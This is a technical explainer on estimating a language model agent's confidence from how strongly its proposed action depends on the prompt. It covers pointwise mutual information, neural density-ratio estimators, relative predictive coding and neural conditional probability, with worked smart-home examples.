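# Estimating a language model's confidence from how strongly its output depends on the prompt

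## What it means to measure confidence by dependence on the prompt

Confidence estimation assigns a number to a language model's output to help a person or program decide how far to rely on it. A language model is a neural network that generates text in response to an input, called the prompt, and its wrong answers can be as fluent as its right ones. Most methods derive the number from the probabilities the model computes as it generates text, from the agreement among several answers to the same prompt, or from a statement of confidence that the model generates. A less common method compares how often an output occurs with the given prompt to how often it occurs in general. For example, if a home assistant proposes turning on the lights whatever the user asks for, the proposal depends little on the request.

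Confidence estimates are needed most for agents, language models connected to tools through which they book trips, edit files or switch appliances on and off. Someone has to decide whether to execute the action an agent proposes, ask the user about it or stop, often from the output text alone. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as deciding when to trust the system and when it should defer, re-plan, ask or stop. Using tools hastily on a vague instruction may cause irreversible mistakes, a danger that motivates *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026). Agents also don't reliably ask when they should. In Noisy-ToolBench, an earlier test reviewed in *AgentAbstain* (2026), agents received requests with missing or ambiguous details and tended to invent the missing ones.

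Tsai, Talbott and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Non-Parametric Uncertainty Quantification for Black-Box Large Language Models and Decision Planning*, built a rule for deciding when an agent should act on a user's request and tried it on a simulated smart home. Their agent lists candidate actions, and a separate neural network scores each one. If exactly one action scores above a threshold, the agent executes it. If several do, the agent asks the user to choose, and if none does, it stops.

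### The quantities

Let x stand for the prompt and a for the action, which may be an answer in words or a step such as switching on a lamp. In a task with several steps, x can include the actions already taken. The conditional probability p(a|x) is how often the action occurs with that prompt. The base rate p(a) is how often it occurs over all prompts, so it is the average of the conditional probabilities, weighted by how often each prompt comes up:

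p(a) = Σ p(a|x) p(x), summed over all prompts x

A base rate therefore belongs to a particular population of prompts. "Sprinkler on" is rarer in requests from people in flats than in those from people with lawns. *PromptNCE* (Woodrow and Piech, 2026), which studies whether language models can estimate such quantities when prompted to, makes the same point about words. How common PUSH is in general may differ from how often people produce it in a word-association experiment.

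The point-wise dependency r(a,x) is the ratio of the two probabilities:

r(a,x) = p(a,x) / [p(a) p(x)] = p(a|x) / p(a)

In the first form, p(a,x) is how often the action and the prompt occur together, and p(a)p(x) is how often they would if they were independent. The ratio is 1 if they are independent, above 1 if they occur together more often than that, and below 1 if they do so less often. It can't be negative, and because p(a|x) is at most 1, it can't exceed 1/p(a), so the ratio can't get very high for common actions.

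Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the point-wise dependency:

PMI(a,x) = log r(a,x) = log p(a|x) − log p(a)

Independence now sits at zero, with positive association above it and negative below. The unit is the bit for logarithms to base 2 and the nat for natural logarithms. Taking the logarithm leaves the order of any set of scores unchanged. Mutual information (MI) is the average PMI over pairs drawn from their joint distribution:

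MI = Σ p(a,x) log r(a,x), summed over all pairs

MI is never negative, although the PMI of a single pair can be. MI summarizes a population of prompts and actions in one number, so it can't be used to judge a single proposal, and the agent needs r or PMI for that.

### Light or sprinkler

Suppose a user asks a smart home to look after the garden this evening, and each request leads to one action. The figures are invented.

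| Action | Base rate | Probability with this prompt | r | PMI (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light on | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| Sprinkler on | 0.02 | 0.30 | 15 | 2.71 |
| Anything else | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.21 | −1.57 |

By conditional probability the light comes first, at 0.6 against 0.3. By point-wise dependency the sprinkler comes first, at 15 against 1.2. The conditional probability answers the question of which action is most likely to go with this request, and someone who must bet on a single action and wants to win as often as possible should follow it. The ratio answers the question of which action this request has made much likelier than usual. It also works backwards, since r equals p(x|a)/p(x) as well: a person who notices only that the sprinkler has come on should think this request fifteen times as probable as before, whereas the light would raise its probability by a fifth.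 (Weighted by the probabilities with this prompt, the PMI column averages about 0.76 nats, and the average of such figures over all prompts is the MI.)

Because r has a ceiling that depends on the action's base rate, a single threshold can exclude some actions whatever the prompt. The light has a base rate of 0.5, so its ratio can never exceed 2, while the sprinkler's can reach 50. A rule that executes only actions with r above 2 would never turn on the light, even when the user types "turn on the light" and the action is certain. For one fixed action, p(a) is constant, so both measures rank the prompts in the same order. They disagree only across different actions, which are what an agent compares when it chooses from a list of candidates.

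Real counts show the same reversal. *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (Church and Hanks, 1990) lists objects of the verb "drink" in 44 million words of newswire text, which a parser had reduced to about 4.1 million subject-verb-object triples. Of the 660 triples with "drink", 43 had "water" as the object and 3 had "martinis". Yet "martinis" has a PMI of 12.6 bits and "water" only 7.2, because "water" is also often the object of other verbs. The published figures imply that "martinis" occurred as an object only three times in the whole corpus, each time with "drink", so its PMI is the highest any object of "drink" could have.

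The ratio is also fragile. One more sentence, about somebody mixing a martini, would have cut it by a quarter. Church and Hanks warn that their measure becomes unstable when the counts are very small, and elsewhere in the article they leave out pairs seen five times or fewer. The smart home score has the same weakness, since it favors rare actions and is also most sensitive to errors in their base rates. Estimating the sprinkler's base rate at 0.01 when it is really 0.02 doubles its ratio to 30, while an error of the same size for the light raises its ratio only from 1.2 to 1.22.

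The effect of the base rate on PMI varies with the task. Woodrow and Piech compare a word-association pair, SHOVE and PUSH, with a pair of sentences that annotators labelled as contradictory. The conditional probabilities are nearly equal, 0.94 and 0.92, but the PMI is 7.54 nats for the first and 1.53 for the second, because PUSH makes up 0.05% of all responses and "contradiction" about 20% of all labels. Across the word-association data, base rates alone reproduced the PMI ranking with a rank correlation of 0.86. On the sentence pairs, which have only three possible labels, the correlation was −0.03. So in a task with thousands of possible outputs, a ranking by PMI may mostly reflect how rare each output is.

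### Three things called confidence

People use "confidence" to mean the model's own probability for an output, the probability that the output is correct, or the strength of association between output and prompt. These three quantities can differ greatly for the same output. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" to 70% of requests for the capital of Australia and to one in a thousand questions overall. Its own probability for the answer is 0.7, and the association is very strong, with r = 0.7/0.001 = 700. But the probability that the answer is correct is zero, because the capital is Canberra.

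*Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) formalizes the first two as the model's distribution over responses and a fixed function that marks each response to a question as correct or incorrect. A confidence score fails to separate right answers from wrong ones when it carries little information about that mark. This condition also applies to r. The formula for r doesn't include correctness, so whether a high ratio goes with a right answer has to be tested experimentally.

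What r measures depends on where the pairs of prompts and actions come from. If they are a model's own outputs, r measures how prompts and actions are associated in those outputs, including the errors. Tsai and colleagues used about 20,000 requests that they had annotated with suitable actions, so their ratio measures how strongly a request is associated with the actions people chose for such requests. This is closer to a measure of correctness, but still not the same. For the request "A day of painting", the annotations include a bright living-room light, and the estimated ratio for that pair is close to 1. The action is correct according to the data, but it would suit many other requests almost as well.

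Which of these quantities someone can measure depends on their access to the model. White-box access means access to the model's probabilities or internal states, including the probability it assigns to an output (its token likelihood). Black-box access means access to the output text alone, which is usually all that customers of a proprietary model have. Black-box methods commonly have the model answer the same prompt several times and compare the answers. Tsai and colleagues object that this multiplies the computation and requires a definition of when two answers are similar. Their network scores an action in one pass without using the probabilities of the model that proposed it, but it requires training on example pairs.

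Asking the agent how sure it is also requires only text, and it adds very little computation. Lin and colleagues tested this on four models in tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

### Ranking well and being calibrated

Researchers judge a confidence score on its discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct outputs above wrong ones. Calibration is how closely the score matches how often outputs are correct. If a score is perfectly calibrated, outputs given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

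The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of correct outputs a threshold accepts against the share of wrong outputs it accepts, as the threshold moves. The area has a simpler reading. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half:

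AUROC = P(S₊ > S₋) + ½ P(S₊ = S₋)

Here S₊ is the score of a correct output and S₋ is the score of a wrong one. A random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

For calibration the usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts outputs into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

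ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in group b − average confidence in group b|

where n_b is the number of outputs in group b and N the total. Zero is perfect.

A score can rank every correct action above every wrong one and still be a poor estimate of probability. If a score gives 0.3 to five correct actions and 0.1 to five wrong ones, AUROC is 1, and any threshold between 0.1 and 0.3 separates the two groups. But actions with a confidence of 30% are right every time, a gap of 0.7, and actions with a confidence of 10% are never right, a gap of 0.1. Each group contains half the actions, so ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.4. If all ten actions instead get a confidence of 0.5, ECE falls to zero because half of them are right, and AUROC falls to 0.5 because the score no longer separates correct actions from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning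 Models* (2026) uses the constant score to explain why it reports both measures.

Actual models show both patterns in milder form. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), the confidence of open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families separated right from wrong answers well but had high ECE. The opposite pattern appears in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares verbal, behavioural and internal signals of confidence. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, too close to tell apart, but the behavioural signal, which is based on consensus among answers, had more than twice the resolution of the verbal one. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each level of confidence departs from overall accuracy. Each signal's ECE came from a different set of questions, so the near-tie is weaker evidence of equal calibration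 than it appears.

ECE compares confidence with observed frequency, so it applies to the point-wise dependency r only after r has been converted into a probability of being correct. An r of 15, for example, cannot match any frequency. Multiplying r by the base rate only gives back p(a|x), which is the probability that the action occurs, not that it is correct. AUROC depends only on how the scores are ordered, so *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on it for signals whose numerical scale is doubtful. AUROC is the same for r and PMI because PMI is the logarithm of r, but it can differ between r and p(a|x) because they can order different actions differently.

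### From word counts to agents

Church and Hanks took the formula for PMI from the information theorist Robert Fano, who set it out in 1961, and estimated the probabilities by counting words in text. Counting doesn't work for whole prompts, because most occur only once. In *MINE* (2018), Belghazi and colleagues instead trained a neural network to estimate mutual information, the average dependence, in complicated data. In *Neural Methods for Point-wise Dependency Estimation* (2020), Tsai, Zhao and colleagues estimated the dependence within individual pairs and tested their estimators on tasks such as matching recorded speech to text. The 2024 smart-home work then applied the approach to a language model's actions, pairing each request with the proposed action.

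## How a neural network learns the point-wise dependency

Tsai and colleagues (2020) used density-ratio estimation, which learns the ratio of two distributions from samples of each, without learning either distribution. The alternative way to get r for a prompt and an action is to train one model of p(a|x) and another of p(a), then divide. One reason they gave for avoiding the division is that it is hard to estimate how often a particular sentence occurs over all prompts.

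The ratio can also be much simpler than the distributions. If actions never depended on prompts, r would be 1 for every pair, no matter how complicated the distribution of English requests was. *Robust Simulation Based Inference* (2025) discusses the same choice between estimating the ratio directly and estimating the distributions, in a field where scientists fit a simulator's parameters to observed data. The ratio there has the same form as r, a joint distribution divided by the product of its marginals (the distribution of each variable alone), and scientists now mostly estimate it directly.

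### True pairs and shuffled pairs

The training data is a list of prompts, each paired with an action. Every row is a true pair, a sample from the joint distribution p(a,x). A shuffled pair takes the prompt from one row and the action from another row chosen at random. Each action is still as frequent as in the full data, but it no longer depends on the prompt, so the shuffled pair is a sample from the product of the marginals, p(a)p(x). A batch of 100 rows gives 100 true pairs and up to 9,900 shuffled ones. A neural network takes in a pair and outputs one number, the pair's score. Training adjusts the network to maximize an objective computed from the scores of both kinds of pair. The methods below differ in that objective.

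Suppose that garden requests make up 5% of all requests in the invented smart home. The sprinkler has a base rate of 0.02 and a probability of 0.3 given a garden request. A garden request is therefore paired with the sprinkler in 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 of the true pairs and 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 of the shuffled pairs. In 100,000 pairs of each kind, that is about 1,500 true pairs and about 100 shuffled pairs, which gives the same ratio r of 15 as before. Shuffling builds the base rate into the comparison, so there is no need to calculate it separately.

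Those 100 shuffled pairs belong in the data even though the sprinkler suits the request, because the product of the marginals includes chance matches. Tsai and colleagues describe shuffled pairs as unassociated in their 2024 smart-home paper, but their example is the sprinkler with "feeling hungry", which is not a chance match. Removing the chance matches would shrink the denominator of r and inflate the ratio for the pairs that fit best.

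### The odds that a pair is true

Tsai and colleagues derived two estimators in 2020. The probabilistic classifier learns to tell true pairs from shuffled ones. Let C be 1 for a true pair and 0 for a shuffled one. Then p(a,x | C=1) is the joint probability p(a,x), and p(a,x | C=0) is the product p(a)p(x). Bayes' theorem turns the ratio of the two into

r(a,x) = p(a,x | C=1) / p(a,x | C=0) = [P(C=1 | a,x) / P(C=0 | a,x)] × [P(C=0) / P(C=1)]

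The first bracket is the odds that the pair is true. The second is the number of shuffled pairs in the training set divided by the number of true ones, which is 1 if there are equally many. In the example, 1,500 of the 1,600 pairs with a garden request and the sprinkler are true, so the probability is 0.9375 and the odds are 15. With ten times as many shuffled pairs, the odds would fall to 1,500 to 1,000, or 1.5, but the second bracket would be 10, so their product would still be 15.

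The classifier outputs a probability m(a,x) that the pair is true, and training maximizes

E_true[log m] + E_shuffled[log(1 − m)]

where E stands for the average over pairs of one kind. A particular pair contributes p(a,x) log m + p(a)p(x) log(1 − m) to this sum. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives

m = p(a,x) / [p(a,x) + p(a)p(x)] = r / (r + 1)

and therefore r = m/(1 − m). The objective in this form averages the two kinds of pair separately, so it gives them equal weight however many there are of each, and the odds need no correction. The correction for numbers applies when every pair counts once. The 2020 paper prints the separately averaged objective together with the corrected odds, which agree only if the two kinds are equally numerous.

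This method turns an unfamiliar problem into one that standard software can solve. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) generalizes the link between training a classifier and fitting a ratio to a broad family of objectives named after the mathematician Lev Bregman. Within this family, each way of training a classifier corresponds to exactly one way of fitting a ratio.

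When the ratio r is high, a small change in the probability m changes it a lot. For example, raising m from 0.990 to 0.995 doubles r from about 100 to about 200. Networks usually compute m from an unrestricted number z using the sigmoid function, m = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Then r = e^z, so z is the PMI, and an error of 0.1 in z changes r by about 10% however large r is.

### Least squares without knowing the target

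Density-ratio fitting, the other 2020 estimator, has the network output an estimate r̂ directly and minimizes its squared distance from the true ratio, averaged over shuffled pairs:

E_shuffled[(r − r̂)²] = E_shuffled[r²] − 2 E_shuffled[r r̂] + E_shuffled[r̂²]

This looks circular, since nobody knows r. But E_shuffled[r²] doesn't depend on the network, so it can't affect which network is best. In the middle term, the definition of r cancels the product of the marginals:

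E_shuffled[r r̂] = Σ p(a)p(x) × p(a,x)/[p(a)p(x)] × r̂ = Σ p(a,x) r̂ = E_true[r̂]

The unknown r has dropped out, and what remains contains only averages of the network's output over pairs that are easy to produce. Dividing by −2 gives an objective to maximize:

E_true[r̂] − ½ E_shuffled[r̂²]

The garden request and the sprinkler contribute 0.015 r̂ − ½ × 0.001 r̂², which peaks at r̂ = 0.015/0.001 = 15.

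The objective contains no logarithm or exponential, which Tsai and colleagues consider its main practical advantage. But its value at the optimum is half the average of r over true pairs, and a few pairs with rare actions and ratios in the thousands can dominate that average. The objective also doesn't force r̂ to be positive.

### PMI from bounds on mutual information

A network that estimates mutual information also learns the PMI along the way. The MINE estimator of 2018 maximizes a lower bound on MI due to Donsker and Varadhan:

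MI ≥ E_true[f] − log E_shuffled[e^f]

The bound is tight when the score f equals the PMI plus any constant, so a score of zero does not necessarily mean independence. A related bound by Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, E_true[f] − E_shuffled[e^f]/e, is tight only when the constant is 1, so subtracting 1 from the optimal score gives the PMI.

Both bounds average e^f over shuffled pairs. A single shuffled pair with a score of 20 adds e^20, about 485 million, to the sum, so the average can depend on whether one such pair is in the batch. Song and Ermon showed in 2019 that the variance of these estimates grows exponentially with the true MI. The logarithm also causes numerical problems when its argument is close to zero. In *Self-supervised Representation Learning with Relative Predictive Coding*, Tsai, Ma and colleagues (2021) trained the same image network with several objectives. With each of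 these two bounds, the values soon overflowed and training stopped.

Logarithms are safer in the classifier. Its objective, written in terms of z, is the same as another MI-related objective based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The optimum of that objective is the PMI with no added constant. Tsai and colleagues still preferred the classifier in 2020 because standard packages already compute its loss in a numerically stable way.

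### Relative predictive coding

Relative predictive coding is a stabilized version of density-ratio fitting, which Tsai and colleagues introduced in 2021 for learning features of images and speech without labels. They wanted an objective that trains stably and also works with small batches, which the popular InfoNCE objective does less well. It adds three positive constants, α, β and γ, and maximizes

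J = E_true[f] − α E_shuffled[f] − (β/2) E_true[f²] − (γ/2) E_shuffled[f²]

With α = β = 0 and γ = 1 this is density-ratio fitting again. To find the best score, write the averages over true pairs as averages over shuffled ones, with r as the weight:

J = E_shuffled[(r − α) f − ½ (βr + γ) f²]

Each pair now contributes a parabola in f that opens downwards, because βr + γ is positive. Setting its derivative, (r − α) − (βr + γ) f, to zero gives the optimum:

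f = (r − α) / (βr + γ)

The score rises steadily with r. At r = 0 it is −α/γ, and as r grows without limit it approaches 1/β, so the optimal score always lies between these two values. To get the ratio back, multiply out to f(βr + γ) = r − α, collect the terms with r, and divide:

r = (γf + α) / (1 − βf)

Completing the squares in J shows where the limits come from:

J = 1/(2β) + α²/(2γ) − (β/2) E_true[(f − 1/β)²] − (γ/2) E_shuffled[(f + α/γ)²]

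Training pulls the scores of true pairs up towards 1/β and the scores of shuffled pairs down towards −α/γ. If a prompt and action occur together in both groups, their score settles at a weighted average of these two values, with weights that depend on r. The method is therefore in effect a classifier that uses squared error instead of logarithms and weights true pairs by β and shuffled pairs by γ. The constant α affects only the zero point and scale of the score.

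The 2024 smart-home work uses α = 1, β = 0.005 and γ = 0.1, so the score f runs from −10 to 200 and is zero at independence. For the garden request and the sprinkler, r = 15 gives f = 14/0.175 = 80, and the inverse gives r = (8 + 1)/(1 − 0.4) = 15. The third column of the table shows how much r changes when f changes by one point, and the last column gives that change as a percentage of r.

| True ratio r | Optimal score f | Change in r per point of f | As a share of r |
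|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0.095 | – |
| 1 | 0 | 0.105 | 10.5% |
| 2 | 9.1 | 0.115 | 5.8% |
| 10 | 60 | 0.214 | 2.1% |
| 100 | 165 | 3.43 | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 195.9 | 248 | 25% |

Going from r = 1 to r = 10 raises the score by 60 points, while going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by only about 31. The scale flattens around r = γ/β, which is 20 here. Pairs with very large ratios therefore can't dominate training as they can in density-ratio fitting, but their scores are also closer together, which makes them harder for the network to tell apart.

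In 2021, Tsai and colleagues chose their constants by how well the learned features worked for classifying images and recognizing speech. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, a non-zero α, a small β and a large γ worked best. Their best result there used α = 1, β = 0.005 and γ = 1. Image classification accuracy is an indirect guide to choosing constants for estimating the ratio for one request and one action, because the spacing of the scores itself matters for that estimate.

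### Negative ratios and magnified errors

The optimal score stays between −10 and 200, but a network's actual score can fall outside that range. In the 2024 work, Tsai and colleagues compute the score as the inner product of a vector for the action and a vector for the prompt, which can be any real number. A score of −20 gives r = (−2 + 1)/(1 + 0.1) = −0.91, which is impossible for a ratio of probabilities. This does little harm if the aim is only to reject weakly associated actions, because −0.91 falls below any sensible threshold, just as 0 does.

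High scores cause a worse problem. A score of 199 gives r = 4,180, a score of 200 requires division by zero, and a score of 201 gives r = −4,220. The action that the network associates most strongly with the prompt can therefore receive the lowest ratio on the list, and a rule that accepts ratios above a threshold would reject it.

An agent that only needs to rank its candidates can avoid this problem by ranking them by f, without converting f to the ratio. If the ratio itself is needed, a designer can pass the network's output z through a sigmoid and stretch the result to the valid range, f = −10 + 210/(1 + e^(−z)). Substituting this into the inverse formula gives r = 20 e^z, which is always positive. The 2021 theory also assumes that the score is bounded, and Tsai and colleagues propose −α/γ and 1/β as the bounds.

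Inside the valid range, the conversion magnifies errors unevenly. The derivative of the inverse formula is

dr/df = (γ + αβ) / (1 − βf)² = 0.105 / (1 − 0.005f)²

At r = 1, where f = 0, the derivative is 0.105. At r = 100, where f = 165, the denominator is 0.175² = 0.0306 and the derivative is 3.43, about 33 times as large. When errors are larger, a score that is too high also changes the ratio more than one that is too low by the same amount. If the score is 10 points too high, a ratio of 100 becomes 148, and if it is 10 points too low, the ratio becomes 73. The same errors turn a ratio of 1 into 2.1 or 0.

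As a percentage of r, though, a one-point error has the least effect at r = 20 and more at lower or higher values, as the last column of the table suggests. Whether the magnified error matters depends on how r is used. It will hardly ever put a pair whose true ratio is 100 on the wrong side of a threshold near 2, but it will often do so when the threshold is near 100 and the pair's true ratio is close to it. Multiplying r by the base rate to recover p(a|x) carries the whole error into the probability.

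All of this depends strongly on γ. With γ = 1, as in the best CIFAR-10 result, the derivative at r = 100 is only 2.2 times that at r = 1. But training is also noisier, because shuffled pairs with high scores then weigh ten times as much in the squared term.

### What the theory proves

At its optimum, each of the three methods gives the true ratio or a score that converts to it exactly. The proofs optimize over every possible function of prompt and action and use exact averages over the two distributions. The derivations above follow these proofs closely.

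For relative predictive coding Tsai and colleagues also proved that the best attainable value of J lies between 0 and 1/(2β) + α²/(2γ), which is 105 for the smart-home constants. When a network and n true and m shuffled pairs stand in for the exact quantities, the estimate of J has an error of order

√[(d + log(1/δ)) / n′]

with probability at least 1 − δ, where d is the number of parameters in the network and n′ is the smaller of n and m. The variance of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/n and 1/m. Both results require a score with fixed limits. The error bound also assumes that a small change in the network's parameters changes its output only slightly, and one version of the variance proof assumes that some setting of the network reproduces the optimal score exactly.

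These guarantees are weaker than they sound. With the smart-home constants, the variance bound is 10,000/n + 4,840,000/m. For 20,000 pairs of each kind, that is about 242, or a standard deviation of nearly 16 for a quantity that can't exceed 105. Tsai and colleagues report much smaller variance in practice than the bound allows, so the evidence that the method is stable comes more from experiments than from this proof. The error bound is of little use when the network has more parameters than training pairs, which is common.

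They also concern J, which is an average over all pairs, whereas an agent needs r for one pair. A network can nearly maximize J and still estimate r badly for a rare pair. If the network scored the garden request and the sprinkler at 130 instead of 80, its estimate of r would be 40 instead of 15, but J would fall by only about 0.22. For a pair a thousand times rarer with the same ratio, the same error would lower J by about 0.0002.

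The corresponding 2020 theorem has the same limit because it bounds the error in mutual information. Tsai and colleagues point out that it proves a good enough network exists without showing how to find it. Gradient descent may settle on a different one. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) goes further for a similar quantity by deriving a rate of convergence for sparse networks that grow with the sample. The denominator of its ratio is an equal mixture of both distributions, so the ratio can't exceed 2. The convergence result concerns a different objective and a restricted class of networks, so it doesn't carry over directly to a network trained on requests and actions.

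### Finite data

With a finite list of pairs, a network that exactly optimizes any one of the objectives can still be useless. Almost every pair of sentences in a text dataset occurs only once, either as a true pair or as a shuffled one, and a large enough network can memorize which is which. In density-ratio fitting, the network can then increase the objective without limit by raising r̂ on the true training pairs. *Alpha-divergence loss function for neural density ratio estimation* (2024) makes the same point about the equivalent Pearson χ² loss, which can fall to minus infinity on a finite sample.

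Kato and Teshima (2020), in *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation*, called this problem "train-loss hacking" and reproduced it in experiments. Capping the network's output didn't solve it, because the estimates stuck to the cap. Their classifier networks also drifted to the largest values they could output, even though the classifier's loss has a lower limit.

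A network trained with relative predictive coding can also memorize its training pairs. The completed squares show that it reaches the maximum of 105 on its training sample by giving every true pair a score of 200 and every shuffled pair a score of −10. These scores convert to an infinite ratio for the true pairs and a ratio of zero for the shuffled ones. The constants keep the objective finite but don't prevent memorization. Preventing it requires the usual precautions, such as small networks, penalties on large weights, and stopping when performance on held-out pairs gets worse.

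Kato and Teshima's own correction requires an upper limit R on the true ratio. They choose a constant C smaller than 1/R, so that p(a)p(x) is at least C times p(a,x) for every pair. The difference E_shuffled[r̂²] − C E_true[r̂²] therefore can't be negative for the exact distributions. On a training sample, it becomes negative when the network inflates r̂ on the true pairs, and the correction then replaces it with zero. The rest of the objective doesn't reward raising r̂ above 1/C, so the inflation stops. For actions, R is easy to find because r never exceeds 1/p(a), so R can be set to 1/p(a) for the rarest action. Kato and Teshima found that R needn't be precise, although a C far below 1/R may hurt performance. They tested the correction on detecting outliers in benchmark data, so its value for language-model actions is unknown.

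Averaging r̂ over held-out shuffled pairs gives a partial check on any of these estimators. The true ratio r averages exactly 1 over shuffled pairs, because p(a)p(x) × r equals p(a,x), which sums to 1. If r̂ averages 5, some estimates are far too high. An average near 1 is weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate, because errors on different pairs can cancel. Density matching, another method in the 2020 paper, constrains this average to be 1 during training.

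No such check covers pairs unlike the training data. The objectives weight each pair by how often it occurs among the true or shuffled pairs, so a prompt or action from outside the data has no direct influence on training. For an action that never occurs in the population, p(a) is zero and r is 0/0, which is undefined. The network still outputs a score, based on how the action resembles those in the training data. Even for actions in the training data, the estimate assumes that the mix of prompts stays the same. If the mix changes, the actions' base rates and the true ratios change too, but the network's scores still reflect the base rates in its shuffled training pairs.

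## Learning the whole conditional distribution

The estimators so far score one pair at a time. Someone running a smart home may also want to know how much water a request is likely to use, or the probability that any outdoor device will come on. *Neural Conditional Probability for Uncertainty Quantification* (Kostic, Lounici and colleagues, 2024) introduces Neural Conditional Probability (NCP), a method that learns the point-wise dependency r in a form that gives all such quantities after a single round of training.

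### The conditional expectation operator

Let f be a function that assigns a number to each action, such as the litres of water it uses. The conditional expectation operator is the map that takes f and returns its expected value given the prompt:

E[f(a) | x] = Σ p(a) r(a,x) f(a), summed over all actions

This holds because p(a|x) = p(a) r(a,x). If the sprinkler uses 100 litres and no other action uses any, the expected use is 0.02 × 15 × 100 = 30 litres for the earlier garden request and 0.02 × 100 = 2 litres for requests in general. If f is 1 for actions in some set and 0 for all others, the result is the probability that the action is in that set.

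The operator is linear in f, so it can be broken up in the same way as a matrix. A singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of terms, each of them a number times a function of the row times a function of the column. For this operator it gives

r(a,x) = p(a|x)/p(a) = 1 + σ₁u₁(x)v₁(a) + σ₂u₂(x)v₂(a) + …

The singular values σ lie between 0 and 1, in decreasing order. Each u and v has mean zero and variance one over the prompts or actions. The u's are uncorrelated with each other, and so are the v's. If prompts and actions are independent, every σ is zero and r is 1. The expansion requires r² to have a finite average over shuffled pairs.

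Suppose half of all requests concern the garden and half the house, half of all actions are outdoors and half indoors, and request and action agree 80% of the time. Garden requests with outdoor actions then make up 0.4 of all pairs, against 0.25 under independence, so r = 1.6. Garden requests with indoor actions make up 0.1, so r = 0.4. Let u be +1 for the garden and −1 for the house, and v be +1 for outdoors and −1 for indoors. One term is enough:

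r = 1 + 0.6uv

Multiplying by the base rate of 0.5 gives the conditional probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2.

### Training and its link to canonical correlation

In NCP, one network computes d features u of the prompt and another computes d features v of the action. The d singular values are trained too. The estimate is r̂ = 1 + q, where q is the sum of the d terms σuv. Once each feature has its mean subtracted, training minimizes

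L = E_shuffled[q²] − 2E_true[q]

This is density-ratio fitting with 1 + q as the estimate of the ratio, apart from a constant and a factor of −2. In the 80% example, let q = s·uv with s unknown. Then q² is always s², and uv averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 over true pairs, so L = s² − 1.2s. L is smallest at s = 0.6, where it equals −0.36. In general, the lowest possible loss is minus the sum of the first d squared singular values.

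Many different features give the same q. For example, doubling u and halving v leaves q unchanged. Kostic and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pushes the features towards mean zero, variance one and no correlation with each other. They prove that if σ_d is strictly larger than the next singular value, only the true singular values and functions minimize the penalized loss, up to rotations among functions that share a singular value. After training, they correct any remaining correlation between features, which is called whitening. On their simplest test problem, centering and whitening together reduced the error from 0.040 to 0.010.

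The loss depends only on variances and covariances of the features, which connects it to canonical correlation analysis, introduced by Harold Hotelling in 1936. That method takes a weighted sum of each of two sets of measurements, with the weights chosen so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. Deep canonical correlation analysis replaces the weighted sums with neural networks. Ramos, Fröhlich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Conditional Expectation Operators via Functional Newton Updates* that if any functions are allowed, the best ones are the singular functions u and v. The correlations they achieve are the singular values. NCP puts these functions back into the expansion to obtain the ratio.

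### Averages over a population and the ratio for one pair

The largest singular value, σ₁, is the maximal correlation, which is the highest correlation that any function of the prompt can have with any function of the action. It can reveal dependence that ordinary correlation misses. Ramos and colleagues generated outputs equal to the square of the input plus a little noise. The ordinary correlation was −0.02, but their estimate of σ₁ was 0.86.

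The chi-square dependence is the average of (r − 1)² over shuffled pairs. It equals the sum of the squared singular values, because the singular functions are uncorrelated and have variance one. It also equals the average of r over true pairs, minus 1. MI is the average of log r over true pairs. In the 80% example, the chi-square dependence is 0.36 and MI is 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4, or about 0.19 nats. When dependence is weak, MI is roughly half the chi-square dependence, and half of 0.36 is 0.18.

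In another home, one request in a hundred is to test the smoke alarm, and the agent always tests it when asked and never otherwise. All other requests and actions count as "other".

| | 80% agreement | Smoke alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal correlation | 0.6 | 1 |
| Chi-square dependence | 0.36 | 1 |
| MI (nats) | 0.19 | 0.056 |
| r when request and action match | 1.6 | 100 (alarm) or 1.01 (other) |
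| r when they don't match | 0.4 | 0 |

The maximal correlation and the chi-square dependence are higher in the smoke-alarm home, while MI is higher in the other home. None of the three measures is very informative about a particular proposal, because averaging removes u(x) and v(a), the parts of the expansion that distinguish one pair from another. In the smoke-alarm home, for example, the maximal correlation is 1, but 99% of the pairs have a ratio of 1.01, barely different from independence.

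### Means, quantiles and probabilities from one model

Substituting the expansion into the operator gives

E[f(a) | x] ≈ mean of f + Σ σᵢ uᵢ(x) × mean of vᵢf

with both means taken over the actions in the training data. Taking f as the output itself gives the conditional mean, and adding its square gives the variance. An indicator gives a probability. For outdoor actions in the 80% example, the mean of f is 0.5 and the mean of vf is also 0.5, so a garden request gives 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the output is a number, indicators of "at most t" for many values of t trace out the cumulative distribution, from which one can read off quantiles and the shortest interval with 90% probability. No new f requires retraining or further sampling.

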